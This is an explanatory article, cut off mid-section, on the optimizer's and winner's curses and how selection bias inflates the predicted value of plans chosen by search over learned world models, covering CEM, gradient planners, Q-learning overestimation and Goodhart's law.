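# How choosing among projects differs from planning by search over a world model

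## What goes wrong when the option with the best estimate is chosen?

The optimizer's curse is the tendency of the option with the highest estimated value to turn out worse than its estimate. It arises when someone compares several options using imperfect forecasts and picks the one with the highest estimate, as when a company chooses an investment project or a government chooses a road scheme. The winner's curse, which affects bidders at auctions, is closely related. Both can occur even when the forecasts are careful and honest. If the forecasts are right on average, the highest will still tend to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to rank first.

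Some of the software that controls robots and simulated agents also chooses the option with the best estimate. A world model, usually a neural network trained on recorded experience, predicts what will follow from a sequence of actions, and a planner searches for the sequence with the best predicted result. Unlike someone choosing among projects, the planner goes through thousands of forecasts for a single decision and creates new options as it searches.

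### Three projects of equal worth

Decision analysts estimate the value of each option open to a client, often as an expected profit, and recommend the option with the highest estimate. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the curse and showed that this procedure disappoints on average even when no single estimate is biased. They define an option's true value as the figure an analyst would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. A real analysis, such as a $50,000 consulting study, yields only an estimate. The error is the estimate minus the true value, so an overrated option has a positive error. Disappointment is the average error of the chosen options over many decisions.

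Their simplest example, which Ben-Haim (2019) reprints in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, has three alternatives, each with a true value of exactly zero. The three estimates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. If someone picks an alternative before seeing the estimates, its estimate will be right on average, but if they pick the alternative with the highest estimate, that estimate will be too high by 0.85 on average.

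Suppose three projects have equal true values, and each estimate is independently as likely to be too high as too low. The highest estimate is too low only if all three are, which happens one time in eight, so in the other seven cases the client chooses an overrated project. Because the projects are equally valuable, only the errors in the estimates determine which one the client chooses. The average overestimate grows as the estimates become less accurate. If each project is worth 10 million euros and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2 million, the highest estimate will average 11.7 million.

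Ben-Haim gives a short proof that the effect does not depend on the bell curve or on independence. Write $V$ for an estimate and $\mu$ for a true value, let $c$ be the chosen option and $b$ the one that is truly best. Then

$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b .$$

The left step holds because no option has a higher true value than $b$, and the right step holds because no option has a higher estimate than $c$. Over many repetitions, the last term averages zero, because the true values alone determine which option is $b$ and its estimate is unbiased like all the others. The first term, the disappointment, therefore averages at least zero. The argument also makes an easily overlooked assumption that the options are on the list before anybody estimates them.

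Disappointment is greatest when the alternatives have equal true values. If one is much better than the others, it will usually be chosen for its true value, and the error in its estimate will have little effect on the choice. To show how quickly disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart, Smith and Winkler gave the three alternatives true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $+\Delta$. The disappointment figures in their paper were wrong. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) traces the error to their simulation and gives new figures.

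| Separation Δ | Average disappointment, corrected | As printed in 2006 | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| 0.6 | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| 1.0 | 0.54 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 2.0 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
| 3.0 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.98 |

The correction matters because it shows that the curse is still sizeable when the options' true values differ. With true values one standard deviation apart, the disappointment is 0.54, more than twice the printed 0.22. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes repeat the old figures.

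The old figure of 0.22 seems to come from subtracting the wrong true value. At a separation of 1.0, the highest estimate averages about 1.22, and subtracting the true value of the best alternative, which is 1, gives 0.22. But the client chooses a lesser alternative in 27 cases out of 100, so the chosen alternative is worth only about 0.68 on average. Subtracting that from 1.22 gives the corrected 0.54. The client therefore expects 0.54 too much, and separately forgoes 0.32 by sometimes choosing the wrong alternative. A badly inflated forecast does not prove that the choice was bad. In the example with equal true values, the disappointment is largest, but the client forgoes nothing because every choice is equally good.

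Economists had noticed the pattern decades earlier. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, traces it to a 1974 note by K. C. Brown on the apparent bias of revenue estimates for capital investments. Brown argued that the estimates for adopted projects will look overoptimistic because firms do not adopt projects with low estimates. Harrison and March (1984) introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between result and estimate, which Smith and Winkler adopted.

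It is harder to say how much of the disappointment in real firms comes from selection. In a 1987 survey reported by Rasmusen, 80% of finance officers at Fortune 500 companies said that the revenue forecasts in capital-budgeting proposals were overstated. Intent made up 37% of their explanations and inexperience 36%. Selection would produce overstated forecasts among adopted projects even without intent or inexperience, but a survey of opinions cannot separate the causes. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö cite the same survey, together with a later study, for the stronger claim that roughly 80% of such forecasts are overstated. They also cite cost overruns in 90% of large transport projects, averaging 27.6%. One would expect such overruns if governments favoured the schemes with the lowest cost estimates, and equally if promoters understated costs to win approval.

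### One oil field and many bidders

The term "winner's curse" comes from the oil industry. In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company bought nearly everything it bid on at a sale of drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the bill strained its budget for a couple of years. Ed Capen, who worked in the company's research department, recalls in AAPG Explorer's *Bidding Science Saved* that management asked the department how to avoid ever repeating the experience. In 1971 Capen and his colleagues Robert Clapp and William Campbell published their analysis, "Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations", where the term first appeared.

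Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, explains the mechanism. Several companies want the drilling rights to one tract. The oil under it is worth the same to all of them, which makes the sale a common-value auction, but nobody knows how much there is. Each company gets an estimate from its own experts. Even if these estimates are right on average, they will vary widely, and companies with high estimates will tend to bid high. The winner is therefore likely to be the company whose experts overestimated the most. Thaler distinguishes a severe form of the curse, in which the winner pays more than the tract is worth and loses money, from a mild form, in which the tract is merely worth less than the winner's estimate. The mild form is disappointment in the sense above. If three companies estimate a tract with the errors of Smith and Winkler's example, the highest estimate will again be 0.85 standard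 deviations too high on average.

Having more rivals makes the winning bidder's overestimate worse. Capen, Clapp and Campbell wrote that a bidder who wins a tract against 50 others should feel "ill." The model in *On Competitive Bidding* later supported their hypothesis under more general conditions.

Bids at the time varied enough for the winner's curse to matter. Thaler quotes the three engineers' figures for the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, where the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million. On 26% of the tracts, the winner bid at least four times as much as the runner-up. The returns on the Gulf leases are more disputed. Walter Mead and two colleagues studied 1,223 leases issued between 1954 and 1969 and found an average loss of $192,128 per lease in present value, with 62% of the leases dry. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau used a lower discount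 rate and different price assumptions for the same sales, and found that the firms would have made a profit even at constant oil prices. But they also found that 12 of the 18 most active bidders would have earned more by lowering all their bids. The records therefore support the mild form of the curse fairly well but don't settle whether the severe form occurred.

A classroom experiment gives clearer evidence because the experimenters knew the true value. In *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, Bazerman and Samuelson (1983) auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to business students in Boston. According to Thaler's summary, the students underestimated the value, guessing $5.13 on average, but the winning bid averaged $10.01 over 48 auctions, so the average winner lost about $2.

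The two curses have the same statistics but differ in who makes the estimates. In the lease sale, many bidders estimate the value of one lease and the auction selects among the bidders, while in project choice one analyst estimates the value of many projects and the client selects among the projects. The analyst can compare all the estimates and judge how far the highest stands above the rest. A bidder sees only their own estimate, and learns that it was probably the highest only by winning. A bidder's loss also depends on the rivals' bids, which determine how much the winner has to bid, whereas a project's value doesn't depend on how many other projects the client considered.

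Both fields have developed remedies. Bid shading means bidding less than one's own estimate, on the assumption that it is the highest of all, as EconPort explains to students. Correction for selection means lowering the chosen option's estimate by the amount that selection probably added to it, and Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian method for this. A post-audit compares forecasts with results for a firm's completed projects, so that the firm knows how far to trust the next forecast.

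### A planner that searches a world model

A world model takes the place of the consulting study. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) traces the idea to planning and control research of the 1970s. In the late 2010s, researchers trained networks to predict future camera images, or to predict a compressed description from which a network could redraw the image. Many recent models, called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPA), predict only the compressed description, a long list of numbers known as a latent state or embedding.

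*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) describes a world model with an encoder that turns an observation into a latent state, a second encoder for actions, and a predictor. Training uses recorded sequences of states and actions. The predictor guesses the latent state that followed each action, and training adjusts the network to bring that guess closer to the latent state that the encoder computes from the actual next observation. The model thus learns to be accurate on the kind of behaviour in the recordings, but nobody has tested it on the action sequences that a planner will later propose.

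To look several steps ahead, the model feeds on its own output. With $z_0$ for the latent state of the present observation, $a_t$ for the action at step $t$ and $P$ for the predictor, the imagined course of events is

$$\hat z_{t+1} = P(\hat z_t, a_t), \qquad \hat z_0 = z_0 ,$$

repeated up to the horizon $H$, the number of steps the plan covers. This is the scheme in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), among many others. The planner then measures how far the imagined end state lies from the latent state of a goal, for instance a photograph of the finished task. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) gives the usual measure, the squared distance $\lVert \hat z_H - z_{\text{goal}} \rVert^2$. This is a cost, so the lowest figure is best. With the sign reversed it becomes an estimated value, and the true value is the same measure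 applied to the state that the robot really reaches. An overrated plan is one whose predicted cost lies below its real cost.

What remains is to find a good plan among infinitely many. The commonest search procedure is the cross-entropy method, or CEM. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, document the settings of a released planner for PushT, a simulated task in which a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block into a given position. One plan consists of thirty small displacements of the pusher, which the model predicts in six strides of five. For each plan the search runs as follows:

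1. The planner starts with a broad probability distribution over action sequences and draws 300 of them at random.
2. The world model predicts the end state of each sequence, and the planner computes its cost.
3. The planner keeps the ten sequences with the lowest cost, the "elites", and discards the other 290.
4. It shifts the distribution to the average of the ten and narrows or widens it to match their spread.
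5. It draws 300 new sequences from the shifted distribution, includes the previous average among them, and repeats the process for 30 rounds in all.

That makes 9,000 predicted costs for one plan. The planner then executes the average of the final distribution, which may not match any sequence it has scored but, after 30 rounds, is usually close to the best of them. The planner in *Two Actions from One State* (2026) also draws 300 sequences for 30 rounds on PushT, but it keeps 30 elites and executes only the first fifth of a plan before observing the scene and searching again.

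Plans chosen by search over a world model can turn out worse than predicted. Jia and colleagues compared predicted with real costs for 112 short tasks on Metaworld, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In one task, the model predicted that the chosen plan would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Over the whole set, the lowest-cost plan of the final round failed 68 times, and each time the real cost exceeded the predicted one, by a median factor of 2.3. These figures cover only failures, where high real costs are expected, so they do not measure the average disappointment over all tasks. A comparison with a plan known to work, taken from a demonstration, is more informative. The model predicted a cost of 0.58 for that plan, whose real cost is zero, and 0.32 for the planner's own choices, so the planner chose overrated plans over one that works.

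A plan can also fail without the curse, because the search never finds a good candidate. On PushT, the same researchers recorded 900 of the candidates for each task and examined 20 failures. In 17 of them, the known solution had a lower predicted cost than every recorded candidate, so the model would have ranked it first if the search had found it.

### Where planning departs from the classical case

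Smith and Winkler's worked examples have two to ten alternatives. Studies cost money, so a firm that commissions one will have narrowed down its options beforehand. For a planner, evaluating another option takes only the computing time for another prediction, and 9,000 options per plan is an ordinary setting.

The firm's list is also complete before the estimates come in, so if a consultant overrates a bridge, no more bridges of the same design are added to the list. In CEM, an overrated sequence gets into the elites, the elites shift the distribution, and the next 300 sequences cluster around them. The short proof above then no longer applies, because the errors help determine which options exist, and the estimate for the best option on the list is no longer sure to be unbiased. Jia and colleagues face the same problem. They derive limits on how far errors can distort the choice from a fixed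 set of candidates, but because CEM adapts its samples, they treat these results as predictions to test on the planner rather than guarantees.

Smith and Winkler noted that the estimates are often not independent in practice. For example, different plans for developing one oil field may all rest on a single estimate of the oil in place. Such dependence is a complication in their examples but normal for a planner, because one network computes every prediction. If the network has learned the wrong friction between pusher and block, the error affects every plan in which the two touch. Some of that error will be the same for all candidates and leave their ranking unchanged, but some will favour one kind of plan over another.

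Finally, a planner has no rivals and pays nothing for the plan it selects. A company at a lease sale can count the other bidders and use their number to judge how far its own estimate has probably overshot. The planner's 9,000 candidates all come from the same search and are scored by the same model, so they are not like separate bidders.

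## How does the bias grow from three projects to thousands of plans?

Suppose that a planner's 9,000 candidate plans were all listed before anyone estimated their value, and that the errors in the estimates were independent. The choice would then differ from choosing among three projects only in the number of options. If all the options are equally valuable and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the disappointment is the average size of the largest error. That is $0.85s$ for three options, about $2.0s$ for thirty and about $3.8s$ for 9,000, so a list 3,000 times as long makes the disappointment only about four and a half times as large. The figure for thirty is in line with a passage from Russell and Norvig's textbook that *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes. The figure for 9,000 is an original calculation, as are the other worked figures below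 that have no source.

The bias grows slowly because large normal errors are extremely rare. The chance of an error above $x$ standard deviations falls roughly as $e^{-x^2/2}$, and the largest of $N$ errors should lie about where that chance is one in $N$. Solving for $x$ gives $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$. Jia and colleagues derive the same rate for a planner's candidates under the same assumptions. The formula applies to very long lists and overstates the disappointment for the three lists here, giving $1.5s$, $2.6s$ and $4.3s$.

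### Longer lists contain better options

Real options differ in value, and a longer list is likely to include some better ones. Let the true values also vary normally, with standard deviation $\tau$ and independently of the errors. Write $m_N$ for the average of the largest of $N$ standard normal draws, so that $m_3 = 0.85$. On average, the highest estimate then stands $m_N\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}$ above the value of an average option. Part of that advantage is real and part is error:

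$$\text{true gain} = m_N\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{disappointment} = m_N\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} .$$

Both parts grow with $m_N$, so their ratio is the same for a list of any length. Suppose projects are worth 10 million euros on average, and the true values and the errors each have a standard deviation of 2 million. The best-looking of three projects then has an average estimate of 12.4 million and an average true value of 11.2 million. For the best-looking of 9,000, the averages are 20.8 million and 15.4 million. The client's average disappointment grows from 1.2 to 5.4 million, but the chosen project is also worth 4.2 million more. Even if the errors were three times as large as the differences in true value, a tenth of the apparent advantage would be real, and this real advantage would also grow with the list.

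In this model, a firm should stop adding options when the next study would cost more than it is likely to earn the firm. A planner can evaluate another plan with almost no compute, so it has no reason to search less and only has to adjust the winning plan's estimated value downward.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They treat the measure as the true goal plus an error and ask how well it still correlates with the goal among the options that score highest on it. When the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the correlation falls towards zero as the selection gets stricter, though extremely slowly. If the errors vary as much as the true values, the correlation is 0.71 over all options and, by their formula, about 0.27 among the top one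 in 9,000. The estimates are therefore a poor guide to which of the leading candidates is best. But as a group those candidates are still far better than the average option, so picking the highest estimate still helps.

### A few very large errors

This slow growth depends on the errors being normally distributed. Under a normal distribution, an error above four standard deviations is about 700 times rarer than one above two. Under a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law with exponent 3, doubling the size of a large error makes it only eight times rarer. With that power law, the largest of $N$ errors grows roughly as the cube root of $N$, so it increases about 14-fold as $N$ goes from 3 to 9,000.

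The table compares normal errors with errors from Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has tail exponent 3. Both kinds of error have a standard deviation of one. The true values are normal with mean zero and standard deviation one.

| Options | Largest error, normal | True value of the choice | Largest error, heavy-tailed | True value of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
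| 3 | 0.85 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 9,000 | 3.8 | 2.7 | 17 | 0.3 |

With up to thirty options, it makes little difference whether the analysts' errors are heavy-tailed, and someone choosing among a handful of projects might never notice. With 9,000 options and heavy-tailed errors, the chosen option is barely better than one picked at random. Its estimate is so high that it is more likely to come from a huge error than from an exceptional true value, because true values that high almost never occur.

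In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove two results about the average true value of options whose estimates exceed a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. If the errors are independent of the true values and have a sufficiently heavier tail, this average falls back to the average of all options. If the errors have a tail lighter than any exponential curve and the true values have no upper limit, it rises without limit.

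For many planners, true values have an upper limit, because a plan can do no better than end exactly at the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyze a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. Stricter selection raises the average true value of the chosen plans at first, but the average then levels off, and further search neither raises nor lowers it. If the average error is a tenth of the range of true values, their formula gives a plateau of 0.90. If the average error equals the whole range, the plateau is 0.58, hardly better than the 0.50 of a random choice.

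They also suggest a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.99 over all options, selecting fewer than the top 14% can be counterproductive, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. For a planner that picks one candidate in 9,000, the rule would require a correlation within about six billionths of 1. But the rule is too strict to serve as a general limit. It would forbid any selection in the heavy-tailed example above, where the correlation is only 0.71, yet picking the best-looking of thirty options there gains 1.3 standard deviations of true value.

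Picking the option with the highest estimate can be worse than choosing at random if large overestimates occur mainly among bad options. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of true values. It gives an example in which low true values tend to come with large overestimates, and selecting ever higher estimates drives the true value to zero, its lowest possible value. Something similar would happen to a planner if its model's largest errors were on plans that knock things over.

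Whether a planner's errors are heavy-tailed is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues used a reward model, a network that scores a language model's answers, to score 16,000 generated texts. The scores were roughly normally distributed. This suggests that the errors are light-tailed but doesn't establish it, because they observed the scores and not the errors. They add that errors and true values are probably not independent in practice.

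World models could produce very large errors even if each error comes from a normal distribution, because some plans are further from the training data than others. Jia and colleagues note that their models' errors grow with this distance. Suppose that one plan in a hundred is so far from the data that its error is typically ten times as large as the others'. A list of three plans will usually contain none of these, but a list of 9,000 will contain about ninety. The largest error in the longer list will then average about $25s$, instead of the $3.8s$ it would average if every plan were ordinary, where $s$ is the standard deviation for ordinary plans.

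Jia and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the number of sequences to choose from. For each of 168 Metaworld tasks, they took 30 recorded action sequences from demonstrations and ran each one in the simulator to find its real cost. They then drew random subsets and used a world model to pick the sequence with the lowest predicted cost. The chosen sequence succeeded in 45% of tasks when there was only one to choose from, 54% when there were five, and 50% when there were all 30, although 95% of the tasks had at least one successful sequence among the 30.

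The costs fit the normal model fairly well. As the list grew from one sequence to 30, the predicted cost of the chosen sequence fell by 0.27 and its real cost fell by 0.14, so about half of the apparent improvement was real. The errors that differed between sequences were typically 0.86 times as large as the differences in real cost. At that ratio, the formula above predicts that 57% of the improvement would be real. The success rate shows that a lower average cost does not always mean more completed tasks.

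The effect of considering more sequences also varies widely between tasks. In the third of tasks where the model ranked the sequences best, going from one sequence to 30 raised the success rate from 47% to 63%. In the third where it ranked them worst, the rate fell from 42% to 32%. The researchers formed these groups after the fact, using the same real costs that determine which choices are good, so some gap between the groups was bound to appear. But independent normal errors can't explain a fall below the success rate of a random choice. In those tasks, the model must have ranked worse-than-average sequences too highly.

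### Many choices in one plan

A plan also combines more choices than a project decision does. Rogard, Gelman and Lu (2007), in *Evaluation of multilevel decision trees*, studied a case between choosing one project and planning a long sequence. In their example, one method of teaching mathematics works better in some school districts and a second method works better in others. Officials test both methods in each district, adopt the one with the higher average score there, and want to predict the resulting national average.

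The natural prediction, which averages the higher of the two scores in each district, is too high. If the two methods are really equal and each district score has an error with standard deviation $s$, the higher score overstates the result by $0.56s$ on average. For a method fixed in advance, averaging over 20 districts would reduce the standard deviation of the error to $0.22s$. But the selected scores are all biased upward, so the bias in the national figure stays at $0.56s$ however many districts there are.

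Smith and Winkler consider one choice among many options, while Gelman's own paper is about many choices between two options. In a July 2026 blog post, he described both as cases of the same principle. The link to planning is clearer if we count national policies instead of districts. Twenty choices between two methods make about a million possible policies, and choosing the better-looking method in each district is the same as choosing the best-looking policy of the million.

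The same bias arises when a plan's predicted value is the sum of the predicted values of its steps. With $b$ possible actions at each of $H$ steps, there are $b^H$ plans, so four actions and 25 steps give about $10^{15}$. Suppose all the plans are equally valuable, and the model's error for each action at each step is an independent normal draw with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Errors in a typical plan partly cancel, so its total error has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25}\,s = 5s$. The plan with the highest predicted value contains the most overrated action at every step. The largest of four errors averages $1.03s$, so over 25 steps this plan is overrated by about $26s$ on average.

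The typical error grows with the square root of the horizon, while the error of the best-looking plan grows in proportion to the horizon. Doubling the horizon to 50 steps therefore raises the typical error only to about $7s$, but doubles the error of the best-looking plan to $51s$. The best-looking plan's error is larger still if the error at each step depends on everything the plan did before. Each branch of the tree then has its own error, so a complete search has more errors to select from, and it overrates the best-looking plan of 25 steps by close to $40s$.

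No planner looks at $10^{15}$ plans. If a planner drew 9,000 at random, with a separate error on every branch, the largest total error would be about $3.8 \times 5s = 19s$. For a fixed number of draws, this error grows only with the square root of the horizon. Random draws do not combine overrated actions, so how close a planner comes to the larger figures depends on how well its search finds and combines them.

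A longer horizon doesn't necessarily make the choice worse. If the true contributions of the steps also vary independently and normally, the true gain and the disappointment both grow in proportion to the horizon, so their ratio stays the same. But a robot that only has to reach a given position can't do better than reaching it exactly. Once the horizon is long enough for some plans to do that, additional steps add more errors to choose among without raising the best attainable value.

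### Estimates built on other estimates

In Rogard and colleagues' trees, choosing alternates with averaging over uncertain outcomes. They point out that several maximizations in a row, with no averaging between them, are equivalent to a single maximization. This applies to a planner whose model predicts one outcome for each action, since its tree of choices reduces to one long list of plans. Repeated maximization becomes a different problem when each maximum is stored and used to calculate the next estimate.

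That happens in Q-learning, a method by which software learns from rewards how valuable each action is in each situation. After an action brings a reward $r$ and leads to a new situation, the method moves its estimate for the action towards

$$r + \gamma \max_a Q(\text{new situation}, a),$$

where $Q$ is the current estimate for each action available there and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum favours overrated actions, so the new estimate is too high on average, and it then enters the estimates for the situations that come before.

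Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the size of one such step. If $n$ actions are equally good and each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, one update overestimates by $\gamma\varepsilon(n-1)/(n+1)$. With five actions that is two thirds of $\varepsilon$, reduced slightly by the discount. To see how it accumulates, suppose that every maximization adds the same average error $c$. The total overestimate $B$ then settles where $B = \gamma(B + c)$, which gives

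$$B = \frac{\gamma c}{1-\gamma} .$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, the overestimate is 19 times that of a single maximization, and with 0.99 it is 99 times. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) found an effect in the same direction in experiments, with less overestimation at lower discount factors. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) found in its experiments that the estimates of the standard methods moved further from the unbiased value as the number of actions increased.

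Thrun and Schwartz saw errors accumulate in a simulated robot that had to find its way to a goal. The highest possible reward was 1, but one type of network often learned values too high by 10 or more. Much smaller errors can also spoil the robot's choices. Over a long path, discounting leaves little difference between the values of neighbouring steps, so a slight overestimate can make a step away from the goal look better than a step towards it. Thrun and Schwartz calculated that $\varepsilon$ must stay below 0.0094 for a path of 60 steps with five actions.

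Luck in the training experience can have the same effect as an inaccurate network. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt tested Q-learning on roulette, with 170 possible one-dollar bets and the option of walking away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average. After 100,000 rounds of updates, in one of the two versions he tried, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were all between $22.63 and $22.67. The overestimation spread to every bet because each one leads back to the same table, where the highest estimate feeds into the estimates of all the bets. In theory, Q-learning eventually reaches the correct values, but after 100,000 rounds it was still far from them.

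Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, found large overestimates in Atari games too, where outcomes involve no chance. In two games with extreme overestimates, scores dropped when the overestimation began. They also proved a minimum for the bias that, like Ben-Haim's proof, doesn't require independent errors. If $m$ actions are equally good and their errors sum to zero without all being zero, the highest estimate is too high by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$, where $C$ is the average squared error. This minimum shrinks as the number of actions grows, but they show that the average overestimate rises when the errors are independent and normally distributed.

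A planner that starts afresh for each decision discards its estimates after acting, so its errors can add up only along the horizon of one plan, not over thousands of updates as they do in roulette. How much they add up depends on how many good alternatives each step offers. Thrun and Schwartz expected little overestimation in games, where usually only a few moves are good, and nearly the maximum in finely divided navigation tasks, where many movements lead to almost equally good places. In a two-player game, the opponent's turns also lower the estimate, because a program that assumes the most damaging reply selects for underestimates on those turns. A robot that pushes a block has no opponent, and many of its small displacements are nearly interchangeable, so its planner faces the conditions in which Thrun and Schwartz expected the most overestimation.

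## What changes when the model's own predictions guide the search?

A firm's list of projects is fixed, but the cross-entropy method (CEM) adds plans to its list as it searches, and when the model overrates a plan, CEM samples more plans like it. The search can therefore move away from the recorded behaviour that the model learned from, towards plans for which the model's errors are larger. It can also move towards the largest errors, which random sampling would almost never find. Calculations for a fixed list leave out both effects.

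### Search drifts towards unfamiliar plans

Suppose that one of a planner's candidates is familiar, meaning that it resembles the recorded behaviour, and the rest are unfamiliar. The familiar candidate has a true value of 1, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.2. Each unfamiliar candidate has a true value of 0, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The errors are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero.

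| Unfamiliar plans | Average estimate of the chosen plan | Average true value of the chosen plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.09 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.24 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 1.60 | 0.19 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.00 |

Because only the familiar plan has any value, the last column is also the chance that the planner chooses it. The planner picks an unfamiliar plan in 41% of cases when there are three of them, and practically always when there are 1,000. A longer list therefore leads to a worse choice here, although the errors are still normal and unbiased, whereas it always led to a better one on the fixed lists with independent normal errors. The highest of 1,000 rough estimates averages 3.2, while the familiar plan's estimate hardly ever exceeds 1.6. With 30 unfamiliar plans, the planner already does worse than a random pick, which would select the familiar plan once in 31 times.

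The example assumes that the familiar plan is better. If some unfamiliar plans were worth 3 or 4, a longer search could improve the result. But when the recordings show people performing the task, most action sequences unlike any in the recordings probably achieve little.

*What Model Does MuZero Learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2024) found that MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays games by searching a learned model, tended to predict rewards less accurately for sequences of actions it was less likely to choose. The researchers trained MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play the Atari game Breakout. In many situations, they compared the model's predicted rewards with the real ones for every possible sequence of four or eight actions.

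MuZero's search normally favours actions that a trained network rates as likely. When He and colleagues gave all actions equal weight instead, planning failed completely in the spacecraft task and in Breakout. It partly worked in the pole task, but far less well than the same search with a perfect model, so the shortfall there came from errors in the learned model. Prediction errors were also smaller in the normal search than in the equal-weight search. MuZero's model learns to predict rewards rather than images or their latent states, so the size of these errors may be different for the planners described here.

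### Following the slope of an error

Some planners also compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the actions raises the estimated value fastest, and adjust the plan in that direction. If the error has a slope, the planner follows that too. Let a plan $a$ consist of $d$ numbers, and let its error be linear:

$$e(a) = s\,(w \cdot a), \qquad \lVert w \rVert = 1 .$$

If a planner draws the $d$ numbers independently from a standard normal distribution, the errors have standard deviation $s$, and a typical plan has length $\sqrt d$. The most overrated plan of that length points along $w$, and its error is $s\sqrt d$, or $\sqrt d$ standard deviations. A random draw has an error that large with probability roughly $e^{-d/2}$, so random sampling needs on the order of $e^{d/2}$ draws to find one.

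A plan of 25 moves in two dimensions has $d = 50$, so the worst direction lies 7.1 standard deviations out. Reaching it by random sampling would take 72 billion draws by the rule of thumb, or about 1.3 trillion by the exact normal probability. The 9,000 draws of an ordinary search would reach 3.8 standard deviations if they were all random. A planner that uses gradients needs only one draw, because a linear error has the same slope everywhere.

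This doesn't make gradient search harmful in itself. Suppose that the true value is also linear, with slope $\tau$ in a direction at right angles to $w$. The planner then moves in a compromise direction, and the best-rated plan of length $\sqrt d$ has

$$\text{true gain} = \sqrt d\,\frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}}, \qquad \text{disappointment} = \sqrt d\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2}} .$$

These are the formulas for a fixed list, with $\sqrt d$ in place of $m_N$. Following the gradient has the same effect as extending the list from 9,000 plans to about a trillion, which nearly doubles both the gain and the disappointment. Following the gradient makes the choice worse if the true value stops rising, as it does at a goal, or if the errors grow with the distance from the data.

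CEM also follows slopes, although it doesn't compute gradients. Suppose that all plans in the linear example are equally valuable and that CEM keeps the ten best-rated of 300 plans each round. After one round, the average of the ten lies about 2.2 standard deviations along $w$. If the error depends about equally on all 50 numbers, the sampling distribution hardly narrows at first, and each of the next few rounds adds almost as much. After four rounds and 1,200 predictions, the centre of the distribution is more than seven standard deviations along $w$.

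This may explain why a direct comparison found little difference between the two kinds of search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) compared planners on a task in which a simulated robot had to drive to a series of goals without entering hazards. The gradient-based planner replaces the model with a linear approximation around the current plan, solves the simplified problem and repeats this up to 40 times. The other planners were CEM and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which also samples plans in rounds but gives better-rated plans more weight when it averages them.

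Younger thought a gradient-based planner might exploit the model's errors more than sampling-based planners would, and compared each plan's predicted return with the return the robot then collected. With a ten-step horizon, all the planners overestimated the return by between 2.05 and 2.19, and the gradient-based planner overestimated least. It overestimated most at longer horizons, but the planners were still close, ranging from 2.20 to 2.44 at 20 steps and from 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. A version that started the gradient steps from a small sampled plan overestimated about as much as the sampling-based planners at every horizon.

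Much of the overestimate of about 2 probably comes not from the search but from the estimate of rewards beyond the horizon that the planners add, which Younger trained to lean towards the better outcomes in the data. The plans are also too short to give gradients much advantage. Each has ten steps of two numbers, so $d = 20$. Random sampling would then need about 260,000 draws to match the worst direction, fewer than the 390,000 or so plans that the samplers evaluated per decision.

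The comparison also leaves out the last 299 steps of each episode. An episode ends as soon as the robot enters a hazard, so this excludes plans made shortly before an accident, and these plans may be the most overrated. The omission could favour the gradient-based planner, which had an accident in 58% of episodes in the main comparison, against 25% for each sampler. Even so, the results don't suggest that sampling avoids the problem or that using gradients makes it much worse.

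### A longer search can lose a good plan

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether plans get worse as the search goes on. An adversarial example is an input that fools an image classifier, such as a mosaic of coloured blocks that they adjusted until a classifier labelled it a tabby cat with a probability of 0.99. By analogy, an adversarial plan is one that the model predicts will reach the goal but that fails when executed.

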